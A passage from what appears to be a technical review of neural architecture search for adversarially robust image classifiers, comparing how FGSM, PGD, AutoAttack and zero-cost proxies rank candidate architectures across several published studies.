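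A ρ of 0.998 still allows ranking errors among the best candidates. The formula for ρ implies an average squared difference in rank of (1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6. For 6,466 architectures, this corresponds to a typical difference of about 118 places, or about 323 for clean accuracy, where ρ is 0.985. Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings match well among poor architectures and less well among good ones, but they give no P@K values.

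Searches on the dataset show how little these displacements cost. Wu and colleagues ran each search 100 times, with 150 candidates per run, and looked up the PGD-20 accuracy of the chosen architectures at 8/255:

| Search objective | Local search | Evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 47.8% | 47.6% | 47.0% |
| FGSM accuracy at 8/255 | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| PGD accuracy at 8/255 | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.1% |

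The highest average robust accuracy of any architecture in the search space is 48.2%. All three search methods did as well when guided by FGSM as by PGD, and local search came within 0.1 points of that maximum. On the clean-trained networks, local search guided by FGSM ended more than ten points below the best PGD accuracy.

Wu and colleagues conclude that searching on robust accuracy finds more robust architectures than searching on clean accuracy, but the advantage is at most 0.3 points at 8/255 and disappears at 3/255. At 3/255, local search guided by clean accuracy reached 69.2% under PGD, compared with 68.9% for both attack-based objectives.

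The composition of the search space probably explains much of this agreement. Nine of every ten architectures may be easy to rank if they lack convolutions. The ten most robust architectures have similar cells, with a 3×3 convolution on most edges and a skip connection on one, and such cells are also good for clean accuracy. FGSM, PGD and clean accuracy could agree much less in a space where all the candidates are competitive.

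Adversarial training also makes the rankings more consistent between datasets. Wu and colleagues found that robust rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 were highly correlated, whereas the PGD rankings of clean-trained networks were almost unrelated across datasets. This supports the view that the rankings of clean-trained networks were largely noise.

### Agreement with AutoAttack

Wu and colleagues report no correlations for AutoAttack, although anyone could calculate them from the published accuracies. They ran Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four parts, on five architectures with zero to four edges removed. At 3/255, FGSM accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 points above PGD accuracy for all five, and Square Attack accuracy was within about a point of PGD accuracy. The five ranked in the same order under all three attacks, but they were easy to rank because their PGD accuracies varied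 widely, from 45% to 69%.

A comparison of published architectures gives more information. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, tested eleven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, among them the larger anti-bandit network and ARNAS, the product of their own search. Three of them had these accuracies:

| Attack | Anti-bandit | ARNAS | ResNet-18 |
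|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 81.3% | 62.5% | 54.6% |
| PGD-20 | 50.5% | 55.9% | 45.9% |
| PGD-100 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| APGD | 29.3% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| AutoAttack | 16.0% | 52.7% | 43.2% |

The FGSM and AutoAttack rankings of the ten networks other than the anti-bandit network have a ρ of 0.98 and differ only by two swaps in the lower half. Adding the anti-bandit network reduces ρ to 0.48, because it ranks first under FGSM and last under AutoAttack. A search that selected by FGSM accuracy would choose it, though its AutoAttack accuracy is 37 points below the best of the eleven. Selecting by PGD-20 accuracy would yield ARNAS, which has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, and the PGD-20 and AutoAttack rankings of all eleven have a ρ of 0.91.

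Ou and colleagues conclude that the anti-bandit network is not really robust. The clean and PGD-20 accuracies they report match those in the original paper to the last digit, so they probably tested the published network rather than training a new one. The fault could therefore lie in those weights rather than in the architecture. A search that scores trained candidates would be misled in either case.

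Eleven networks are a small sample, and one outlier accounts for the whole drop. But a single outlier can decide the result of a search. If it has the highest FGSM accuracy, the search will return it, even if FGSM and AutoAttack agree on a thousand other candidates. PGD training makes such cases less likely, but evidently did not prevent this one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, offers broader but less relevant evidence. Its score combining FGSM and PGD led to the same conclusions as AutoAttack for nearly all the types of training and architecture compared. However, most of the models without adversarial training had less than 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, leaving little difference in accuracy by which to rank them.

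### Shared weights and separate training

Ning and colleagues also took their reference ranking from a supernet. Their ρ of 0.97 shows that FGSM can replace PGD-7 within the supernet, but not whether either score predicts which architecture will be most robust after adversarial training on its own.

Robust architecture searches have often assumed that networks rank similarly with weights inherited from a supernet and after separate training. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), which introduced the RobNet family of architectures, relies on a nearly monotonic relation between the two accuracies, so it skips the retraining. *Tiny Adversarial Mulit-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (2021) states that the most important requirement of its method is that inherited weights predict performance well.

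Tests on clean-trained networks give reason for doubt. *FairNAS* (2019) reports that most supernet methods of the time had a very poor Kendall's τ between the two rankings. Even a slow method that partly trained the candidates averaged only 0.474, so it put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

One remedy is to fine-tune each candidate separately, as RobNet's search does for three epochs before attacking it. Ning and colleagues tried this, but the candidates were less accurate than after a simple recalculation of the normalisation statistics. The supernet's scores were meaningless without that recalculation.

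The width of the supernet also changes the ranking. One architecture, chosen for its high score in the 24-channel supernet, scored 0.594 there, while another scored 0.572. In the 64-channel supernet the order reversed, with scores of 0.636 and 0.648. When Ning and colleagues predicted the scores in one supernet from those in the others, the best of their seven curves gave an average ρ of 0.92. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM changed the ranking less than changing the width did.

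Suppose that PGD-7 scores in a supernet agree with PGD accuracy after separate training at a ρ of s. Since FGSM and PGD-7 scores agree at 0.97, the agreement between FGSM scores and the final accuracy must lie within

0.97s ± √((1 − 0.97²)(1 − s²)).

If s is 0.6, this range is 0.39 to 0.78. FGSM scores could be somewhat better or considerably worse than PGD-7 scores, but their usefulness would depend mainly on s, which Ning and colleagues did not measure.

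One result suggests that supernet rankings differ from rankings after separate training. The τ between clean and PGD-7 accuracy was only 0.28 in the supernet, while the ρ between clean and PGD-20 accuracy was 0.985 among the separately trained networks of NAS-RobBench-201. The difference between the τ and ρ scales is far too small to explain this gap. Shared weights may weaken the correlation in the supernet, but the two search spaces also contain different architectures.

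Differentiable searches, which share weights by blending the operations, did badly when Wu and colleagues looked up the architectures they chose in NAS-RobBench-201. The architecture from DARTS had 21.3% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, and the one from AdvRush, which adds a curvature penalty, had 33.0%. Random search with clean accuracy as its objective reached 47.0%, although it could look up 150 fully trained candidates. Blending may have caused the poor results, so supernets that train one candidate at a time might not have the same problem.

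A direct test would be to train a single supernet for the NAS-Bench-201 space on PGD-7 images, score all 6,466 architectures in the space with FGSM and PGD, and compare both rankings with the accuracies Wu and colleagues published. This would measure s without training any more architectures separately.

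## Architectures found with cheap objectives, tested with PGD, CW and MI-FGSM

Another way to judge a search objective that takes little compute is to run a search with it, train the resulting architecture and test the trained network with a stronger attack. This tests the whole procedure, including the search method and the final training, but it yields much less data than a rank comparison because a search that takes hours or days produces only one architecture.

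### Thirteen searches on CIFAR-10

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Robust Neural Architectures via Comprehensive and Reliable Evaluation*, an early account of the A^3D platform, argued that FGSM and PGD overestimate robustness and can therefore lead a search to the wrong architecture. In the fuller account, Sun and colleagues ran five differentiable search methods twice each, once with the loss on FGSM images in the search objective and once with the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Besides DARTS and PC-DARTS, they used three other variants:

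- NASP turns the blend of operations into a definite choice before each update of the architecture weights.
- FairDARTS adds a penalty that pushes each architecture weight towards 0 or 1.
- SmoothDARTS slightly perturbs the architecture weights while it trains the ordinary weights.

Sun and colleagues also ran random search, differential evolution and random search with a supernet, all with FGSM accuracy as the objective. Each of the 13 searches returned one cell. They stacked 20 copies of each cell and trained the resulting network for 50 epochs. They list no attack in the settings for this final training, so it was almost certainly standard training.

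The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 0.01, or about 2.6/255. PGD, CW and MI-FGSM each took seven steps.

| Search method | Objective | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Jacobian | 89.1 | 58.6 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| DARTS | FGSM | 92.9 | 58.0 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| PC-DARTS | Jacobian | 88.0 | 55.2 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 46.2 |
| PC-DARTS | FGSM | 91.4 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 44.6 | 43.2 |
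| NASP | Jacobian | 93.7 | 53.8 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| NASP | FGSM | 93.4 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| FairDARTS | Jacobian | 92.1 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| FairDARTS | FGSM | 93.6 | 58.2 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 45.0 |
| SmoothDARTS | Jacobian | 94.0 | 56.6 | 42.2 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| SmoothDARTS | FGSM | 92.7 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Random search | FGSM | 88.6 | 54.2 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
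| Differential evolution | FGSM | 92.3 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Random search with a supernet | FGSM | 93.1 | 54.6 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 37.8 |

Under PGD, the Jacobian objective gave the better architecture with three of the five differentiable methods and the FGSM objective with the other two. The average accuracies over the five methods are close, at 46.1% for the Jacobian objective and 45.2% for FGSM, but some individual methods had large differences in opposite directions. With DARTS, the Jacobian architecture had 51.2% accuracy and the FGSM architecture 38.8%. With SmoothDARTS, the Jacobian architecture had 42.2% and the FGSM architecture 53.0%.

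Sun and colleagues conclude that the right objective depends on the search method. They also compared the mix of operations in the 13 cells. The DARTS cell found with FGSM has the most separable convolutions, and the supernet's cell has the most skip connections. Both did badly. The SmoothDARTS cell found with FGSM has a more varied mix and did best. They infer that too much of any one operation harms robustness.

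Chance could explain both patterns. Each combination of method and objective had only one run, and a differentiable search can return a different cell when it starts from different random weights. Repeated searches would be needed to tell whether a gap of 11 or 12 points comes from the objective or from chance.

There is little sign that minimising an FGSM loss during the search generally favours architectures that resist FGSM in particular. On average, the five FGSM-guided networks lost 13.0 points between FGSM and PGD, and the five Jacobian-guided networks lost 11.0, but the whole difference comes from DARTS. With the other four methods, the average drops were 11.4 points for the FGSM objective and 11.9 for the Jacobian.

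All 13 networks were more accurate under every attack than ResNet-18, MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, three hand-designed networks trained the same way. The hand-designed networks had PGD accuracies between 25.6% and 34.2%. The table includes no architecture drawn at random from the search space, and a random cell might also beat ResNet-18, so the result is weaker support for the two objectives than it seems.

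The searches that used more computation showed no visible benefit from it. Differential evolution with FGSM took 12 GPU days and reached 45.2% accuracy under PGD, while SmoothDARTS took less than one GPU day and reached 53.0%. Differential evolution and the two random searches may have done worse because they scored candidates after adversarial training, while the final networks had standard training.

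### Agreement between the attacks

Sun and colleagues give no rank correlations. The following values of Spearman's ρ are computed here from the accuracies of the 13 searched architectures:

| | PGD | CW | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| PGD | | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CW | | | 0.98 |

The ranking of the networks changes mainly between one-step and multi-step attacks. Among the multi-step attacks, replacing cross-entropy with CW's score gap or adding momentum hardly changes it. Each network's accuracy under CW and MI-FGSM is within 1.2 points of its accuracy under PGD, and CW is slightly weaker than PGD on nine of the 13 networks. However, the three multi-step attacks use the same norm, budget and number of steps, so their agreement is little evidence about attacks that differ more, such as Square Attack.

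FGSM overestimates robustness by amounts that vary too much between architectures to preserve their ranking. FGSM accuracy exceeds PGD accuracy by 7.4 points for the DARTS architecture found with the Jacobian and by 19.2 points for the one found with FGSM. This 11.8-point difference is larger than the entire range of FGSM accuracies in the table, which is 7.4 points. As a result, the two DARTS architectures are only 0.6 points apart in FGSM accuracy, although they are 12.4 points apart in PGD accuracy.

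Two architectures cause most of the disagreement between the FGSM and PGD rankings. The DARTS architecture found with FGSM ranks sixth under FGSM and twelfth under PGD, while the PC-DARTS architecture found with the Jacobian ranks tenth under FGSM and fourth under PGD. Removing these two would raise ρ from 0.70 to 0.88. Keeping all the searched architectures and adding the three hand-designed networks, which take the last three places under both attacks, would instead raise it to 0.84. A correlation over a mixed set of networks can therefore overstate how well FGSM ranks architectures found by search.

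FGSM accuracy identifies the top architectures better than a ρ of 0.70 suggests. The three architectures with the highest FGSM accuracy are also the best three under PGD, CW and MI-FGSM, though in a different order. The FairDARTS architecture found with the Jacobian has the highest FGSM accuracy, but its PGD accuracy is 2.4 points below the best.

In NAS-Bench-201, FGSM accuracy ranked clean-trained networks much as clean accuracy did, but that pattern is also absent here. Among these 13 architectures, clean accuracy has a ρ of −0.16 with FGSM accuracy and −0.45 with PGD accuracy, though with so few architectures neither value is clearly different from zero. All 13 are fairly accurate on clean images, so the set has no broken networks that would rank last on both clean and adversarial accuracy.

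With 13 architectures, the 95% confidence interval for the value of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The accuracies are also noisy. All but one of the accuracies under attack are multiples of 0.2%, so Sun and colleagues apparently used 500 test images, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 13 FGSM accuracies have a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, so sampling noise may account for much of the difference between them. PGD accuracies vary about twice as much. Since every attack presumably used the same images, a sample that was unusually easy or hard for one network would shift its score under all of them. This would make the rankings agree more, especially those of the three similar attacks.

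The short training adds further uncertainty, because accuracies after 50 epochs may partly reflect how quickly an architecture learns. Hosseini and colleagues trained networks with the same eight operations and the same number of cells for 600 epochs and reached more than 97% clean accuracy.

### A search guided by a stronger attack

If FGSM misleads a search, a stronger attack should give a better result. Sun and colleagues tested this with a composed attack, a sequence of up to three attacks whose total perturbation stays within the budget. A separate search program chooses the attacks, along with their loss functions, sizes and numbers of steps. They ran random architecture search once with FGSM accuracy as the objective and once with accuracy under the composed attack:

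| Test | Search guided by FGSM | Search guided by the composed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| FGSM | 54.2% | 55.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 43.6% | 50.6% |
| CW, 7 steps | 44.6% | 50.8% |
| MI-FGSM, 7 steps | 43.4% | 50.6% |
| Composed attack | 41.6% | 49.4% |

The architecture from the second search is 7 to 8 points more accurate under the composed attack and PGD, but 5.6 points less accurate on clean inputs. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a stronger attack makes a better objective.

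But FGSM ranks these two final networks in the same order as the stronger attacks do. If the FGSM-guided search had compared them in this form, it would also have chosen the second, so the comparison does not show that FGSM ranks the wrong architecture higher. The search samples architectures at random, so the FGSM-guided run may never have drawn the better one. Or the candidates may have ranked differently after the adversarial training they received during the search.

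The other searches also weaken the case. SmoothDARTS with the FGSM objective found an architecture with 92.7% clean accuracy and 53.0% accuracy under PGD, both higher than for the architecture found with the composed attack. The architecture that DARTS found with the Jacobian objective was also more accurate on both measures. At least in these single runs, the choice of search method made as much difference as the strength of the attack.

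For most of the searched networks, seven-step PGD lowered accuracy almost as much as a composed attack did. Sun and colleagues tuned a composed attack on the FairDARTS architecture found with the Jacobian, then ran it on five of the FGSM-guided architectures. Accuracies were 0.2 to 2.0 points lower than under PGD. The SmoothDARTS architecture kept 52.8%, and the next best kept 45.2%. On the three hand-designed networks, another composed attack lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.8 points more than PGD did.

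### Attack results for DSRNA

Hosseini and colleagues compared their two architectures, one from the search with certified bounds and one from the search with Jacobian norms, with the products of earlier robust searches. RobNet comes from a supernet search with adversarial training. SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV come from searches that attack the architecture weights during training, as a variant of SmoothDARTS does. The table gives accuracy in percent:

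| Architecture | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: PGD-100 | CIFAR-10: CW | ImageNet: FGSM | ImageNet: PGD-100 | ImageNet: CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | 54.98 | 49.24 | 47.19 | 39.74 | 37.14 | 25.73 |
| RobNet-free | 58.38 | 52.57 | 46.95 | – | – | – |
| SDARTS-ADV | 63.84 | 56.77 | 42.67 | 48.09 | 46.54 | 36.86 |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | 65.29 | 56.83 | 42.58 | 48.25 | 46.59 | 36.69 |
| DSRNA, certified | 69.88 | 59.93 | 63.01 | 50.89 | 45.39 | 43.64 |
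| DSRNA, Jacobian | 68.92 | 59.47 | 62.87 | 48.69 | 43.79 | 43.17 |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM and PGD-100 rank the six networks identically, even though Hosseini and colleagues ran FGSM at about 2/255 and PGD at 8/255. Under CW, the two DSRNA architectures remain the top two, but the order of the other four is reversed. The differences between the two RobNets and between the two DARTS-family architectures are tiny, but both RobNets trail the DARTS-family architectures by at least four points under PGD and lead them by more than four under CW.

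CW is an L2 attack in this comparison, so the reversal could come from the norm, the loss or both. The norm is the more likely cause, because the PGD and CW rankings were nearly identical in tests by Sun and colleagues, where both attacks used the same norm and number of steps.

On ImageNet, both DSRNA architectures lead under FGSM but fall behind SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV under PGD-100. The Jacobian architecture is 0.4 points ahead of PC-DARTS-ADV under FGSM and 2.8 points behind it under PGD. The accuracies are averages of five runs with standard deviations below 0.2 points, so the reversal is not sampling noise. The ρ between the FGSM and PGD rankings is 0.2, though five networks are too few for the value to mean much. Hosseini and colleagues describe their architectures as on par with SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV under both attacks.

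On MNIST, the Jacobian architecture ranked second of five under FGSM, fourth under PGD-100 and first under CW. Its good results under CW fit its search objective, since the Frobenius norm matches L2 attacks. But the certified architecture also far outperforms the competitors under CW on all three datasets, so the choice of norm in the Jacobian objective cannot fully explain these results.

The absolute accuracies on CIFAR-10 are hard to believe. Hosseini and colleagues report 97.4% and 97.5% clean accuracy for their two architectures and describe the final training without mentioning an attack. Networks with standard training usually lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD at 8/255, yet these kept about 60% accuracy after 100 PGD steps. The attacked networks may have been adversarially trained separately, in which case the clean accuracies come from different weights, or PGD may have missed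 many adversarial examples. The RobNets' clean accuracies of 78.6% and 82.8% are typical of adversarial training, so the networks being compared may differ in training as well as in architecture.

### Attack results for AdvRush

Mok and colleagues report that their architecture, found with a curvature penalty, had 55.91% accuracy under FGSM after standard training and 50.04% under AutoAttack after seven-step PGD adversarial training. The network was trained differently for each figure, so the difference between them does not measure how far FGSM overestimates robustness.

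Some of their results compare the curvature penalty with other versions of DARTS after adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Search | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS with PGD in the search, 50 epochs | 82.25% | 55.31% | 46.87% |
| DARTS, 60 epochs | 84.01% | 59.40% | 52.03% |
| AdvRush, 60 epochs | 87.30% | 60.87% | 53.07% |

The methods rank in the same order under both attacks. The penalty improves on plain DARTS by about one point under PGD-20 and three points on clean images, so much of its gain was in ordinary accuracy. The search that used PGD did worst by a wide margin. It ran for ten fewer epochs, but the result still suggests that using a stronger attack during the search does not guarantee a more robust architecture.

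### NERO-Net before and after adversarial training

Valentim and colleagues trained their evolved architecture and the one evolution started from, using both standard and adversarial training. They repeated each kind of training ten times, so their results depend less on chance in training than most of the comparisons above.

Valentim and colleagues seeded their search with NSGA-Net, which an earlier evolutionary search had produced. They chose its search space partly because earlier tests had found that NSGA-Net had some resistance to FGSM. They ran evolution five times for 100 generations, with four mutated offspring per generation, so each run evaluated 400 candidates. Between the early and the last generations, the FGSM accuracy of the best candidates rose by more than 18 percentage points. The best candidate overall had 87.5% clean accuracy and 33.3% accuracy under FGSM.

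Valentim and colleagues penalise networks that put almost every image in one class, because some preliminary runs had drifted towards them. They also penalise any candidate whose training loss becomes infinite or undefined, and skip the attack in both cases. Even without the first penalty, the final fitness formula would have made it hard for one-class networks to win. Such a network with 10% clean accuracy and perfect resistance to FGSM would have a fitness of 0.11, compared with 0.80 for the eventual winner. The one-class penalty would matter more in a search that gave robustness a larger weight.

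After evolution, they trained both architectures for 350 epochs on clean images, and separately for 200 epochs on PGD-7 images. The L∞ budget is 8/255 and the L2 budget is 0.5. Accuracy under attack counts only the images that a network classifies correctly without an attack:

| Attack | Seed, standard training | NERO-Net, standard training | Seed, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
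|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| PGD-20, L∞ | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| AutoAttack, L∞ | – | – | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| FGSM, L2 version | 54.99% | 58.35% | 76.25% | 77.88% |
| PGD-20, L2 | 0.28% | 8.69% | 64.45% | 72.83% |
| AutoAttack, L2 (two of its attacks) | – | – | 60.79% | 70.98% |

With standard training, evolution improved accuracy under FGSM, which it was selecting for. NERO-Net scored eight points higher than its seed, a gap several times larger than the variation between repeated trainings. But PGD-20 reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero, and Valentim and colleagues write that it would be misleading to call their architecture robust.

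NERO-Net's gain over the seed in fitness, which evolution maximised, is much smaller. With test accuracies measured after long standard training, the fitness formula gives 0.885 for NERO-Net and 0.883 for the seed. In this formula, the seed's two-point lead in clean accuracy nearly cancels NERO-Net's eight-point lead under FGSM.

Adversarial training reversed the L∞ ranking, putting the seed ahead by 4.8 points under FGSM, 6.1 under PGD-20 and 6.7 under AutoAttack. Because the seed leads even under FGSM, the reversal comes from the change in training. A search that had used FGSM on adversarially trained candidates would have ranked the seed higher.

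The gap under AutoAttack remains when accuracy is measured over all test images, with NERO-Net at 33.96% and the seed at about 40%. The NERO-Net paper's abstract gives about 40% as the evolved network's overall accuracy, but that is the percentage of images classified correctly before the attack that the network still classified correctly under it.

Under L2 attacks, NERO-Net leads even after adversarial training, by 1.6 points under the single-step attack and by 10.2 points under AutoAttack's two PGD variants. The search did not target L2 robustness, so Valentim and colleagues count this lead as an added benefit of their L∞ search and argue that it makes up for the weaker L∞ result. The size of the perturbation budget may also contribute to this lead. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 2.3/255, so the test may favour a network that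 resists small changes well but fails sooner as they grow. Testing both networks at several L∞ budgets would show whether this is the reason.

Valentim and colleagues offer two explanations for the L∞ result. NERO-Net has 26.7 million parameters and the seed has 3.4 million, so the larger network may need more data and longer training. They also used the same adversarial training settings for both networks, and these may suit small networks better. In preliminary experiments with standard training, changing only the training settings measurably affected accuracy under attack.

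Both explanations are plausible but untested, and neither easily accounts for the ten-point lead in L2. An undertrained network would probably do worse under both norms. Adversarially training NERO-Net for longer, with settings tuned to its size, would test them directly and require no new search.

The search may also have selected for training settings, since each candidate's optimiser, learning rate and batch size evolved together with its layers. A candidate's FGSM accuracy therefore reflected both its settings and its architecture. Training the winner for 350 epochs with a fixed recipe, instead of its evolved settings, raised its FGSM accuracy from 33% to 48%, a larger change than the difference between the winner and its seed.

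It is unclear whether the fittest architecture after standard training is also the fittest after adversarial training. Fitness after standard training predicted fitness after adversarial training well across NAS-Bench-201, but many architectures there are easy to rank. NERO-Net and its seed are both strong networks, and the FGSM score after standard training ranked them in the wrong order. Adversarially training the winners of all five evolutionary runs, not only the best one, would give a first indication of how often this happens.

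## Robustness scores of untrained networks

In searches such as NERO-Net, training takes most of the time, so a faster attack does little to shorten the search. A zero-cost proxy is a score computed without training, from a network with random weights, usually with a few passes over one small batch of images. This takes a few seconds per architecture, so a search can score thousands of candidates in a few hours.

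### How a score can come before training

A network with random weights classifies no better than chance, so its accuracy gives no information about its architecture. But the architecture already determines how gradients grow or shrink through the layers, and therefore how easily the network will train. It also affects how differently the network responds to two images, which matters for learning to tell them apart. Both are reasons to expect a link between an untrained network's robustness score and its clean accuracy after training.

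The scores of untrained networks are less directly linked to robustness, because training changes the slope and curvature near each image. But if the robust architectures are mostly the ones that train well, any score for trainability will rank them correctly, even if it measures neither slope nor curvature.

### Fifteen scores on NAS-Bench-201

The 15 scores that Lukasik and colleagues compared fall into these groups:

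| What the score measures | Scores |
|---|---|
| How differently the network responds to different images | jacov, epe-nas, nwot |
| Size of the gradients with respect to the weights | grad-norm |
| Slope or curvature with respect to the image | Jacobian norm, largest Hessian eigenvalue |
| How much the network depends on particular weights or channels | snip, grasp, synflow, fisher |
| How complex a function the network can express | zen |
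| Size of the network or its weights | parameters, FLOPs, l2-norm, plain |

Jacov computes a Jacobian for each image in a batch and gives a high score if these Jacobians are weakly correlated. Nwot records which units are active for each image and gives a high score if the patterns differ. Snip estimates how much removing weights would change the loss. Synflow multiplies the absolute values of the weights and uses no images. Of the 15 scores, only the Jacobian norm and the Hessian eigenvalue come from work on robustness.

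Lukasik and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the scores. They used 80% of the 6,466 architectures for training and tested on the rest. The accuracies come from the clean-trained networks that Jung and colleagues attacked, with all attacks at 1/255. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The "one score" rows use only the score on which the full forest relied most, named after each value:

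| Dataset and input | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all 15 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, one score | 0.84 (jacov) | 0.41 (snip) | −0.31 (jacov) | 0.002 (jacov) | 0.16 (snip) |
| CIFAR-100, all 15 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, one score | 0.74 (nwot) | 0.12 (snip) | 0.09 (nwot) | 0.28 (nwot) | −0.004 (jacov) |
| ImageNet16-120, all 15 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
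| ImageNet16-120, one score | 0.61 (jacov) | −0.003 (jacov) | 0.58 (jacov) | 0.64 (jacov) | 0.44 (jacov) |

Scores of untrained networks predict FGSM accuracy better than PGD or APGD accuracy on CIFAR-10, but worse on ImageNet16-120, where a single score predicts APGD accuracy slightly better than it predicts clean accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but it rules out any general claim that such scores fail under stronger attacks.

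They conclude that one score is enough to predict clean accuracy but that robust accuracy requires several. Lukasik and colleagues kept this conclusion in the 2024 journal version. The R² values near zero probably understate how well single scores predict. With the usual default settings, each tree fits its training data almost exactly, so a forest with one input copies the accuracies of the architectures with the nearest scores, including the noise in them. A score unrelated to accuracy would then have an R² of about −0.46, not 0. Compared with that baseline, jacov has a moderate association with APGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one with PGD accuracy. Another score might also predict better alone than the one the full forest relied on most.

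The scores carry much of the same information. On CIFAR-10, removing the most important score left the R² for predicting clean and FGSM accuracy together at 0.92 and lowered the R² for clean and PGD accuracy only from 0.81 to 0.79.

However, the high values for all 15 scores are of limited use to a search, because the forest learned from about 5,170 architectures that someone had already trained and attacked. In a new search space, a program would first have to train and attack a sample of networks. The results don't show how small that sample could be.

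### CRoZe

Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023) object in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* that nwot contradicts what robustness requires. It gives higher scores to networks whose activations differ more between images, whereas a robust network should have similar activations for an image and its perturbed copy. The two aims are compatible, since a network can separate a cat from a truck and still respond alike to two versions of the cat, but nwot does not test for the second because it never compares an image with its perturbed copy.

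Their own score, CRoZe, makes that comparison. It works as follows:

1. Give the network random weights θ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them on a batch of clean images.
2. Make a second network by moving each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, by a fixed fraction of the layer's size.
3. Attack the second network with FGSM to get perturbed images.
4. Pass the clean images through the first network and the perturbed images through the second. Record each layer's output z, the gradient g of its weights, and its weights after one training step, θ₁.
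5. Compare the two networks layer by layer and add up the results.

With r marking the second network, and cos the cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones), the score is

CRoZe = Σₘ (1 + cos(zₘ, zₘʳ)) · (1 + cos(θ₁,ₘ, θ₁,ₘʳ)) · |cos(gₘ, gₘʳ)|,

where the sum runs over the layers m. If a layer has similarities of 0.9 for its outputs, 0.99 for its weights and 0.5 for its gradients, it contributes 1.9 × 1.99 × 0.5 = 1.89. The calculation takes three forward and three backward passes.

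The formula takes an absolute value, so gradients in exactly opposite directions count as much as identical ones, even though with opposite gradients a training step on clean images would undo a step on perturbed images. The score is also a sum of nonnegative terms, so a network with more layers can score higher without being more consistent in any of them.

Ha and colleagues checked whether training changes the ranking by computing the score for 300 architectures after one training step and again after full training. The two rankings were strongly correlated (ρ = 0.970). Random weights are therefore a good substitute for trained ones when computing this score, but the correlation does not establish that the score measures robustness.

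For that, they adversarially trained 500 random architectures from NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10 and attacked them. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score and the resulting accuracies:

| Attack | CRoZe | Number of parameters | synflow | grad-norm | nwot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.678 | 0.635 | 0.659 | 0.600 |
| FGSM | 0.417 | 0.341 | 0.355 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| PGD | 0.501 | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.381 |
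| CW | 0.220 | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.240 |
| AutoAttack | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.280 |

CRoZe agrees best with accuracy under every attack in the table except CW. Its lead over the number of parameters is only 0.07 under PGD and 0.08 under AutoAttack, and counting parameters requires no images, gradients or attack. CRoZe agrees more closely with accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack than under FGSM, even though it uses FGSM images.

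These values are hard to reconcile with NAS-RobBench-201, where clean and PGD-20 accuracy have a ρ of 0.985 across the same search space. If the two rankings were that similar here, a score with a ρ of 0.723 with clean accuracy would have at least 0.59 with PGD accuracy, but CRoZe has 0.501. The clean and robust rankings of the 500 networks must therefore differ more than those in NAS-RobBench-201, perhaps because of how Ha and colleagues trained them.

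Among clean-trained networks on CIFAR-10, CRoZe had a ρ of 0.823 with clean accuracy and 0.826 with FGSM accuracy at 8/255. The two accuracies rank these networks similarly, so the second correlation adds little information. FGSM accuracy at 4/255 correlated more strongly with grad-norm than with CRoZe on CIFAR-100, and more strongly with nwot than with CRoZe on ImageNet16-120.

Ha and colleagues also used CRoZe to choose among 5,000 architectures in the DARTS search space, then adversarially trained the one it selected. DrNAS, in the table below, is a differentiable search method that optimizes clean accuracy. The mean also includes the attacks SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, and LGV, which transfers adversarial images from other networks.

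| Search | Search time | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | Mean of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRoZe | 4.7 hours | 84.28% | 52.17% | 19.13% | 48.14% | 55.94% |
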